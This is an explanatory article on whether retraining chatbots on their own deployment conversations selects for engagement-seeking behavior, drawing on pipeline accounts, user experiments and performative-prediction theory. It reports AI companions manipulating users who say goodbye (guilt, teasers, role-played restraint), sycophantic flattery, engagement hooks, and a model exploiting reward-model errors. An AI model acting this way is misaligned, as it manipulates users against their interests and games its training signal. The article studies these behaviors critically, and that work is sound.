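# Can retraining on deployment conversations select for engagement-seeking model behavior?

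## How chat models learn from their own conversations

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The company behind the chatbot records what people type and what the model answers, and often trains later models on that record. Real conversations contain the requests people actually make, in their own words, along with the model's mistakes. They also contain signs of what users enjoyed, and a reply can be enjoyable without being very useful. Can repeated training on these conversations produce a model that keeps people talking, even if nobody at the company set that as a goal? The question became public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with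 sycophancy* (2025), the update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A deployment log is the stored record of conversations between users and a released model, with any ratings or reactions attached. A user signal is anything a user does that can be used in training, such as pressing thumbs-up, choosing between two replies, or sending another message. Engagement-seeking behavior is model behavior that makes a conversation longer, or a return visit more likely, without a matching benefit to the user. The last condition matters because a good answer can also prolong a conversation, as when it leads a student to ask a tutor a second question.

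### From a log to the next model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. The chatbot explains how, then offers to write a stain-removal guide for the whole household. The person had not wanted a guide, but types "sure", skims the result and presses thumbs-up. The company now has a log of two messages, two replies, their times and a rating.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides model development into data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and improvement after deployment. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text in general. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions in a certain manner, and the best-documented uses of conversation logs are in this stage.

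Companies seldom publish details of what happens to their chat logs. The fullest account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Millions of conversations are too many to train on, so the team first filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and then samples to fixed proportions. At least 10% of the examples must be opening turns, no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, and the sample must include both short and long chats. These steps are already selection, which here means any step that makes some logged replies or candidate models count for more than others in what the company releases next.

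If the wine-stain conversation survives, its simplest use is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the conversation up to one of the replies, and training makes that reply more probable, including its closing offer. The model learns by imitation, so the result depends on the examples. OpenAI uses a broad set of "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", and training on an existing model's replies passes on that model's habits. Nie and colleagues mostly keep the user's side of a logged conversation and have a model write several new replies to it. A scoring program picks the best reply, which enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. This is called rejection sampling, and the team repeats it on recent traffic for each new version.

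The scoring program is a reward model, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Its usual raw material is paired comparisons: an annotator reads a conversation with two possible replies and marks the better one (at Meta, the more engaging one). The reward model gives each reply *y* in a context *x* a number *r(x, y)*, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

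P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a reward model can rank replies without having a threshold for a good enough reply.

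Similar models can predict the reactions of users instead of annotators. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate the chance that a user would react to a reply with a thumbs-up, a heart or a thumbs-down, write feedback, or send another message within ten minutes. They call the chance of another message p(continue). In the wine-stain log, both p(continue) and the thumbs-up would count in favor of the replies. The team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on its annotators. Of the user signals it tried, it used only p(continue) and the thumbs-up, to choose examples for rejection sampling.

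Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. The model writes replies to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more probable. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the reply. It acknowledges that their relative weights shape the resulting model. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can make a habit more extreme than it is in any logged example, because it rewards any reply that scores well, whether or not anyone has written it before. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Meta's reference model is a running average of earlier checkpoints, so it changes as training proceeds.

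On user traffic, the reward model preferred replies from the twelfth version of Meta's model to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but on internal test conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. Live users then engaged slightly less deeply with the twelfth version than with its predecessor. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. They also reward only the next reply to a fixed piece of conversation. This set-up doesn't train the model to plan a long conversation, though a signal like p(continue) does cover one message beyond the reply.

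A candidate model has to pass a release gate, often an A/B test in which the company randomly assigns users to the new model or the current one and compares what they do. Meta typically gives each group 10% of traffic for a week and measures engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people use the product, and engagement depth, how much they use it if they use it at all. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its A/B tests. It also runs offline tests, safety tests and hands-on trials by its own experts. A release gate accepts or rejects a whole model, so a habit that arose by accident in training can get through because of how users react to it, even if no reward targeted it.

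The released model then talks to users, and its conversations fill the next log. A retraining round is one cycle of release, logging and training. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year.

### Who trains on consumer chats

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. The companies' terms differ mainly in how users can opt out.

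OpenAI may train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opts out, as it explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and it uses data from business customers and API developers only if they opt in.

In August 2025, Anthropic asked consumer users of Claude to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agree (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training goes ahead unless the user turns the setting off. The terms exclude incognito chats but let Anthropic train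 safety models on conversations it has flagged for review (Anthropic, *Is my data used for model training?*, 2026). Users who change their minds can keep their chats out of future training runs, but not out of models already trained on them (Anthropic, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

Google can train its generative models on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Human reviewers read some of these chats, judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google does not train on temporary chats. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among the training data it adds on a rolling basis, and a March 2026 clarification in its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) extends this to messages people choose to share with those features. In 2024, Meta offered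 an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, but users elsewhere could keep their chats with its assistant out of later training by deleting them, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Facebook also uses the prompts, replies and feedback it collects from Meta's AI features to help personalize content and advertising, according to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

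Ratings are an exception to several of these opt-outs. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out. When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback to Google, the company collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats along with it. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Among people who have declined training, the conversations that still reach OpenAI's or Google's training data are therefore largely those that prompted a user to give feedback. It is hard to tell from outside how much this matters, because the companies' terms cover what they may do with a chat but not how many chats they use, at which stage, or with what weight.

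### Target, stand-in and imitation

Engagement can enter this pipeline in three ways, and the difference decides what there is to explain.

In the clearest case, engagement is the stated goal of training. Nie and colleagues set out to raise engagement breadth and depth, asked annotators which reply was more engaging, and tested models for engagement before releasing them. The training succeeds if their characters keep people talking. Neither metric measures whether the extra conversation benefits users.

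In another case, the company wants helpful replies but cannot check helpfulness at scale, so it uses thumbs ratings, choices or return visits as a proxy. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold users' attention and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. People do return to useful products, but they also return out of habit or attachment, and a count of returning users does not distinguish between these reasons.

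A user's decision to send another message is even harder to interpret. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In conversations of more than one turn, 40.4% of messages were new requests, 26.5% were renewed attempts with some feedback on the reply, 4.8% repeated the same request, and 1.25% expressed praise; the rest were opening requests. So about 43% of follow-up messages came from people trying again. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages. Jin and colleagues treat such a message as a sign that the reply fell short. They have the model revise its reply in light of the complaint, then train it to prefer the revision. With p(continue), Meta instead takes another message as an indication of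 "engaging and satisfactory content". Both interpretations may be right in their own setting, since people bring tasks to ChatGPT and come to Meta's characters for company or entertainment. But a general-purpose chatbot serves both kinds of user, so a developer who counts continued conversation as success there will reward some replies because they failed and the user had to try again.

Finally, a company may use recorded conversations for supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate its own old replies. This process uses no ratings, so any push toward longer conversations would have to come from which conversations are in the log and how much of the log each one fills.

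Real pipelines combine these methods. Meta's, for example, uses annotators, user signals and recorded traffic. Whether training selects for engagement-seeking is hardest to determine when a company uses a signal as a proxy for quality or only trains the model to imitate logs, because the company can truthfully say it never asked for engagement, and its stated goals are not evidence of what its training selects for.

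### The argument in five premises

The worry that retraining selects for engagement-seeking behavior rests on five claims:

1. Some model behaviors lengthen conversations, or bring users back, without helping them.
2. Deployment logs, or the user signals in them, favor these behaviors.
3. Training on such logs or signals makes the behaviors more frequent in the next model.
4. The next model's logs carry the same bias, so the effect accumulates over retraining rounds.
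5. Nothing else in training or at the release gate cancels it.

The claim that a behavior is engagement-seeking is about users as much as models. The unrequested stain-removal guide lengthened a conversation, but if the person uses it for years, the offer helped them. Showing that a behavior is engagement-seeking therefore requires some measure of benefit to the user besides the length of the chat.

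When training uses a signal as a stand-in for quality, the second premise is that users reward the behavior, through thumbs, choices or further messages, more than its usefulness warrants. When the model simply imitates logged conversations, the behavior only has to make up a larger share of the log than of the replies people needed, whether or not users reward it. The third premise is that the model learns the behavior from this bias in the data. It might not, because the bias could be too weak or inconsistent to learn from, or because the model might instead learn something harmless that accompanies the behavior, such as a friendlier tone.

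If the first three premises hold, each new model will be somewhat more inclined to prolong conversations than the model whose conversations it learned from. If the fourth also holds, this effect accumulates over successive rounds of training. Suppose a model ends 20% of its replies with a needless offer, and one round of training multiplies the odds of such an offer by 1.1. If every round starts from the same original model and uses the same logs, the share stays near 22% however often the company retrains. If each round starts from the previous round's model and multiplies the odds by 1.1 again, the share reaches 39% after ten rounds. Whether the effect accumulates depends on how much of the old model, its replies and its users' reactions carries over into the new one.

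The fifth premise is the broadest because it covers everything else in the pipeline. Annotators who dislike padding, examples written by people, penalties for drifting from a reference model, and testers who notice that something feels off all affect the result. The argument holds only if these influences together are too weak to offset the effect of the logs, or if they don't affect the behavior at all.

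## Which behaviors count as engagement-seeking

The first of the five premises is that some behaviors lengthen conversations or bring users back without helping them. Testing this premise requires a more precise definition of engagement-seeking.

Take one feature of a reply, such as a closing offer, and imagine the same reply without it. Let ΔE be the extra use that the feature causes, counted in further messages or return visits and averaged over everyone who receives the reply. Let ΔB be the extra benefit to those users, and ΔC what the extra use costs them, mostly in time. The feature is engagement-seeking if

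ΔE > 0 and ΔB < ΔC

Engagement-seeking behavior leads people to use the chatbot more, although the extra use is not worth their time. Suppose 100 people receive a closing offer. Each takes two seconds to read it, and 20 accept it and spend a minute on the result, so together they spend about 23 minutes. If the result saves five people ten minutes of work each, the offer is worth making. If it saves only two people ten minutes each, the offer is engagement-seeking, even though those two were right to accept it.

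Helpfulness can shorten a conversation as well as prolong it, since a good answer may settle the question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as excessive agreement or flattery, which depends on what a reply says, regardless of what the user does next. Sycophancy can also shorten a conversation, because someone who hears that a draft is perfect has no reason to ask for corrections. It is engagement-seeking only when it makes people stay or return and the extra use does them too little good.

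Conversation length also changes for reasons unrelated to wording. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzes 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. About 23% of conversations included a second question. When the first answers took 2.7 times as long to arrive, that share was roughly two percentage points lower. A faster server can therefore lengthen conversations, and a company that only compares average lengths before and after an update could mistakenly attribute the increase to the new model's conversational style.

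### Behavior, effect and aim

A behavior can count as engagement-seeking whether or not the model wants the user to stay. The behavior itself is visible in the text, such as a closing question. Its effect is the change it makes in what users do, which is visible only across many conversations. An aim would be something inside the model, such as a plan to keep the user talking that guided its choice of words.

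Retraining can select for a behavior that keeps users in the conversation whether or not the model has that goal. If replies that end with a question draw more follow-up messages, and a developer trains on the replies that drew them, the next model will end more of its replies with questions. Evidence that a model lacks the goal therefore doesn't count against the first premise.

### Five hard cases

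Suppose a student spends two hours working through calculus problems with a chatbot and leaves able to solve them. The session's length alone doesn't show engagement-seeking, because the student gained from it. But splitting a short explanation into six messages and asking "Ready for the next part?" after each is engagement-seeking if the student learns no more that way.

A programmer also spends two hours with a chatbot because each fix it proposes introduces a new bug. The faulty fixes count as engagement-seeking under the definition because they prolong the conversation and help nobody. This result is awkward, since most people would call the fixes plain failures, but it follows from leaving aims out of the definition. A training signal that counts further messages doesn't distinguish bad fixes from hooks either. Other signals may, since the programmer is likely to press thumbs-down or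 switch to a competitor.

Offering a next step can be useful. When someone asks for a cover letter, for example, the chatbot might offer to adapt their résumé to the same job, which many applicants would want. Whether such offers count as engagement-seeking depends on the model's habit across users, because a model that ends every reply with an offer will make many that nobody needs.

A teaser is harder to classify because the user does benefit from continuing. For example, a chatbot gives a bread recipe, then says that most bakers make one mistake that ruins the crust and asks whether the user wants to know what it is. The next message contains real information, but the model could have put it in the first reply. The teaser should therefore be compared with a reply that includes the tip, and by that comparison it adds only an extra exchange. ChatGPT's teaser endings of March 2026 were of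 this kind.

In the last case, a user says it is time for bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely. The user has already said they want to leave, so it is harder to argue that staying is good for them. This case also has the best experimental evidence.

### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or wellness aids. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people classified each one.

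Among the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, which shows that a companion app can operate without them. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The audit does not show whether companies wrote these tactics into their apps or models learned them from training data.

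De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people saw a farewell exchange in an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

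| Reply to the farewell | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

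All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The teaser added the most time, about 80 seconds, while the others added about 25 to 50. These effects are modest, and the participants were paid and had no particular reason to hurry. But participants were randomly assigned, so the replies caused the difference.

The extra time does not seem to have helped people much. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many of the others stayed out of politeness or curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity but not how much people expected to enjoy more conversation. Expected enjoyment is only a rough measure of benefit, but this result gives no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. The teaser worked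 equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

The last column of the table shows that the clingier replies, which keep people in the conversation a little longer, also make them want to quit the app. The teaser doesn't have this effect. Training on conversation length would therefore reward all of these tactics, while training on return visits might weed out the clingy replies and keep the teaser. This assumes that what people say they would do with an imaginary app predicts what they would do with a real one.

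The audit also covers only replies to farewells, which most users don't see because they leave without saying goodbye. In real conversations with three chatbots, users typed a farewell 12% to 23% of the time, though more often after long exchanges.

### Flattery and return visits

The evidence on sycophancy concerns the other half of the definition, whether people come back. Cheng and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is and found that, across 11 models, replies affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. When readers had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

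Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that sided either with them or with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

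People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also rated themselves roughly 0.6 to 1 point more likely, on a seven-point scale, to use the same source again for similar questions. The flattering replies made people more confident that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

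On this evidence sycophancy looks engagement-seeking, because people intend to return to a model that leaves them worse at handling their quarrels. But the live chats had a fixed number of rounds, so they could not be used to test whether flattery lengthens a conversation, and nobody checked whether participants actually returned. The sycophantic model was compared with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The quarrels in the live experiment were real, but there was no verdict on who was in the wrong, so some of the people the model backed may have been in the right. The two experiments with imagined quarrels do not have this last problem.

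The experiments provide stronger evidence that users give higher ratings to sycophantic responses than that sycophancy keeps users talking. A developer who trains on ratings would have those higher quality scores in the data without waiting to see which users return.

### Ordinary questions and offers

None of these experiments tests the most familiar candidate, the polite question or offer at the end of an ordinary reply. The farewell teaser is similar, but it worked by hinting at something withheld. With an offer like "Would you like a shopping list too?", the user can see what they would get by accepting.

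Real chat logs offer some indirect evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The team used a language model to label the messages for 28 kinds of content, then estimated how many messages followed each kind, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

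These are correlations among people with unusually intense attachments, and Moore and colleagues point out that such talk could result from heavy use as well as promote it. For example, someone who already intends to chat for a long time may be the one who brings up love. The labels also do not identify closing questions or offers separately. A trial would settle the matter for ordinary offers if it randomly removed them from otherwise identical replies, counted further messages, and later asked users whether they got anything from the extra exchanges. A company with a release gate already has most of what it needs to run such a trial.

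So the first premise holds for at least one behavior, the teaser after a goodbye, and probably for sycophancy. Whether it holds for everyday offers is still an open question, and probably depends on how well the offer fits the request.

### What benchmarks measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with rules for scoring the replies. Its 660 prompts, many written with a language model's help, are meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative behavior, including "user retention". Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also scored all the replies.

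User retention was among the most common behaviors, appearing in 77% of replies on average. Llama 3 70B had the highest rate at 97% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest at 41%. All of the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are out of date.

Kran and colleagues' user retention category is narrower than its name suggests and mostly captures companionship talk. A reply counts as user retention if it tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is, and the test prompts ask for friendship and emotional support. In one, a person who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to chat for a while. A warm answer gives that person what they asked for, but it may well score as a violation. Companionship talk may bring people back, and Moore and colleagues' correlations fit that idea. But the category doesn't cover teasers,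 such as a recipe that ends on a cliffhanger, so a model could end every answer with one and still score well.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to the definition used here. It tests models against nine rules of social behavior, using 969 opening messages taken or adapted from WildChat. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that go beyond the user's request to prolong a chat, bring the user back later or build emotional dependence. The paper's examples include cliffhangers and encouragements to return. A judge can at least use the text to check a reply against what the user asked for, though that is not quite the same as what benefits the user, since people welcome some help they never requested.

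Across all nine rules, the September 2026 models differ widely. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6-Astra in 19.2%, Claude-Opus-5.5 in 28.6% and Gemini-3.8-Flash in about a third. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the worst rate of all 26 models at 67.3%. These overall rates are weak evidence about engagement hooks, because the other eight rules cover matters such as flattery and failing to disclose being an AI. On the hooks rule, Grok-4.7 again did best, more than 50 percentage points ahead of the worst model, and Claude-Opus-4.6 broke the rule in 36% of checks. The rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led some model to break a rule.

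Scoring hooks is less reliable than scoring most of the other behaviors. Claude-Opus-4.6 found hooks in 49% of the relevant replies, while GPT-5.4, given the same replies and instructions, found them in 79%. In a small check against human annotators, Claude-Opus-4.6 agreed with them on hooks 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%. The annotators agreed with each other on 19 of 20 replies, so people may recognize a hook more easily than models do. Paraphrasing a user's message without changing its meaning also flipped the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any rule. A difference of a few points between two models' hook scores is therefore weak evidence that their behavior differs.

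Testing only the first reply can also miss hooks. Huang and colleagues searched WildChat for conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did. Of the 273 violations they confirmed, 126 were hooks, far more than any other kind.

Both benchmarks score the text of replies without involving a user who might stay or leave. Their scores can show that a behavior has become more common from one model to the next, which is the kind of evidence required for the third premise, but not that the behavior lengthens conversations or leaves users worse off.

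## What performative prediction proves about repeated retraining

One retraining round may make a behavior only slightly more common. Small changes add up, as the fourth premise requires, only if each model passes on its bias through the data it helps create. Performative prediction is the theory of learning when a released model changes the data that later models learn from. It grew out of forecasting, so most of its results are about models that predict a number, and applying them to a chatbot takes some care.

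*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) first gives the example of a bank. The bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's records then partly reflect its own forecasts, and the bank trains its next model on those records.

### Stable models and optimal models

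Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. They call D the distribution map. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z, and the performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

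A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A model is a performatively stable point if the company can collect the data it causes, fit the best model to them, and get the same model back. Stability is therefore easy to check, but to check optimality the company would have to know what data every other model would have caused.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias shifts toward the forecast. If a forecast of 50% makes heads come up 70% of the time, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point, then the stable forecast is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. This forecast is too high on average, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared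 error from 0.188 to 0.183.

The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or changing the data into something easier to predict. Plain retraining is only learning, because it takes the latest data as given and never compares the data that different models would cause. A release gate that uses an A/B test does make that comparison, because each test group reacts to a different model. The gate can therefore favor a model for the way that model changes its users.

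### When retraining settles

Retraining need not reach a stable point, and the main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which it does. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when θ moves by one unit. The curvature γ describes how sharply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift by one unit. If

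ε < γ/β

then there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

To see why, suppose the released model is one unit away from the stable point. The data then shift by up to ε, which changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ. The best-fitting model moves in response by at most εβ/γ, and it moves less when the loss curves more sharply. If this ratio is below one, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point, but if it is above one, retraining can move the model farther away.

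With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. For example, if the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction, and the first prediction is zero, retraining with ε = 0.5 produces predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which approach 2. With ε = 2, it produces 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the predictions grow without limit.

The other conditions matter too. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, however weakly the data react. Retraining can also fail to converge when a small change in predictions causes a jump in the data. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is one half or less and 0 when it is higher. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Such jumps are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. For example, a school may help only the students whose predicted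 chance of graduating falls below some number.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way around this problem. In the alternating example, predictions settle near one half if the developer retrains on all the data so far, not just the latest batch. More generally, they prove that many standard learning methods produce a series of models that is stable on average, however people respond. This means that no single model would have predicted the data from the whole series better than the series did. The result also holds when the data depend on every model released so far, not only the current one.

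This is the broadest stability result available, but it applies to the series of models as a whole. To get a stable system from it, a company would have to pick one of its past models at random for each user, and companies normally release the newest. When the data change strongly in response to the model, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractically hard to compute.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with real credit records, in which loan applicants changed three of their features to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. A version that adjusted the model a little each round, instead of refitting it completely, also converged in some cases the theorem does not cover. The theorem's condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so a system that violates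 it may still converge.

### Hardt's stable signal

We can conclude little from these results about products that strongly influence their own data. A video platform, for example, strongly influences what people watch by choosing what to show them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies this situation and finds that retraining can still converge.

In Hardt's main example, the platform predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. A high prediction therefore leads to more watching. For a video *x*, the average watch time is

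watch time = *a* · *q*(*x*) + *b* · *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the released model's prediction and *b* is the strength of the feedback. The stable signal *q*(*x*) is the part of the training target that does not depend on which model was released, and *a* is its strength. (Hardt writes *f*\*, α and β for *q*, *a* and *b*; this β has nothing to do with the one in the earlier theorem.)

The platform fits its next model to the observed watch times by minimizing squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. Adding such a penalty is called regularization. Without it, the best prediction is the average watch time, and the penalty divides that by 1 + δ. The update rule is therefore

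*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* · *q* + *b* · *f*ₜ) / (1 + δ)

Setting the new prediction equal to the old one gives the fixed point:

*f* = *a* · *q* / (1 + δ − *b*)

Each round multiplies the gap to this fixed point by *b*/(1 + δ). If feedback is positive, retraining converges if and only if *b* is less than 1 + δ. Without a penalty, the threshold is one, as in the squared-error example above.

Suppose the stable signal is 10 minutes for video A and 5 minutes for video B, but the first model predicts 4 minutes for A and 12 for B, which ranks them in the wrong order. The table shows how both predictions change as the model is retrained, with *a* = 0.1.

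| Retraining rounds | *b* = 0.9, no penalty: A / B | *b* = 1.2, no penalty: A / B | *b* = 1.2, penalty 0.5: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 12.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 / 11.3 | 5.8 / 14.9 | 3.9 / 9.9 |
| 5 | 6.5 / 9.1 | 17.4 / 33.6 | 3.6 / 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 50.7 / 87.3 | 3.4 / 2.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 / 5.9 | 340 / 553 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| Limit | 10 / 5 | none | 3.3 / 1.7 |

With feedback of 0.9, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round. The model's own influence is nine times as strong as the signal, but the signal still determines the outcome because it pushes in the same direction every round while the initial mistake fades. A overtakes B only in the tenth round, which would take most of a year at Meta's pace of about one release a month.

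Feedback also amplifies the signal's effect. Video A's signal directly adds one minute of watch time (*a* · *q* = 0.1 × 10), but the prediction ends at ten minutes. When *b* is below one, feedback eventually multiplies the signal's direct effect by 1/(1 − *b*). So even an effect that stops growing can become much larger than it was after one round.

With feedback of 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B stays ahead, so the first model's mistake becomes permanent. On a real platform, people's limited time would impose a ceiling long before the predictions reached 340 minutes, and the formula would stop applying. A penalty of 0.5 makes the gap shrink by a fifth each round, because 1.2/1.5 is 0.8. The ranking becomes correct in the eighth round, but the predictions are too low. The model predicts 3.3 minutes for video A, which people watch for five. The low predictions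 do no harm if the platform only needs to know which video to put first.

Developers of chat models also use a penalty, but theirs usually pulls the model toward a reference model, while Hardt's pulls every prediction toward zero. With a fixed reference model, the same algebra still gives convergence for *b* below 1 + δ, but the end point includes some of the reference model's habits. If the reference is the previous release, the gap is multiplied by (*b* + δ)/(1 + δ) each round. This factor is above one whenever *b* is above one, so the penalty slows the runaway growth without stopping it. When *b* is below one, the penalty slows convergence but doesn't change the end point.

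Normalization is Hardt's other way to control strong feedback. After each round, the platform rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size, keeping only their proportions. Hardt measures how far these proportions are from those of the stable signal as an angle φ, and proves that

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (*b*/(*a* + *b*))ᵗ · tan(φ₀/2)

The fraction is below one for any positive *a*, so the proportions approach the signal's no matter how strong the feedback is, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal. Strong feedback slows the approach, though. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.2, the bound shrinks by about 8% a round.

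A developer can also use the model to measure feedback. In the first column of the table, video A's prediction rises by 0.6 minutes in the first round and by 0.54 in the second. The ratio of the two changes, 0.9, is *b*, and the developer can use it to calculate the end point without waiting for more rounds. A company could in principle do this with the frequency of closing offers in three successive releases. But Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the signal or the feedback varies over time, so the company would have to change nothing else between releases, and real releases differ in many other ways.

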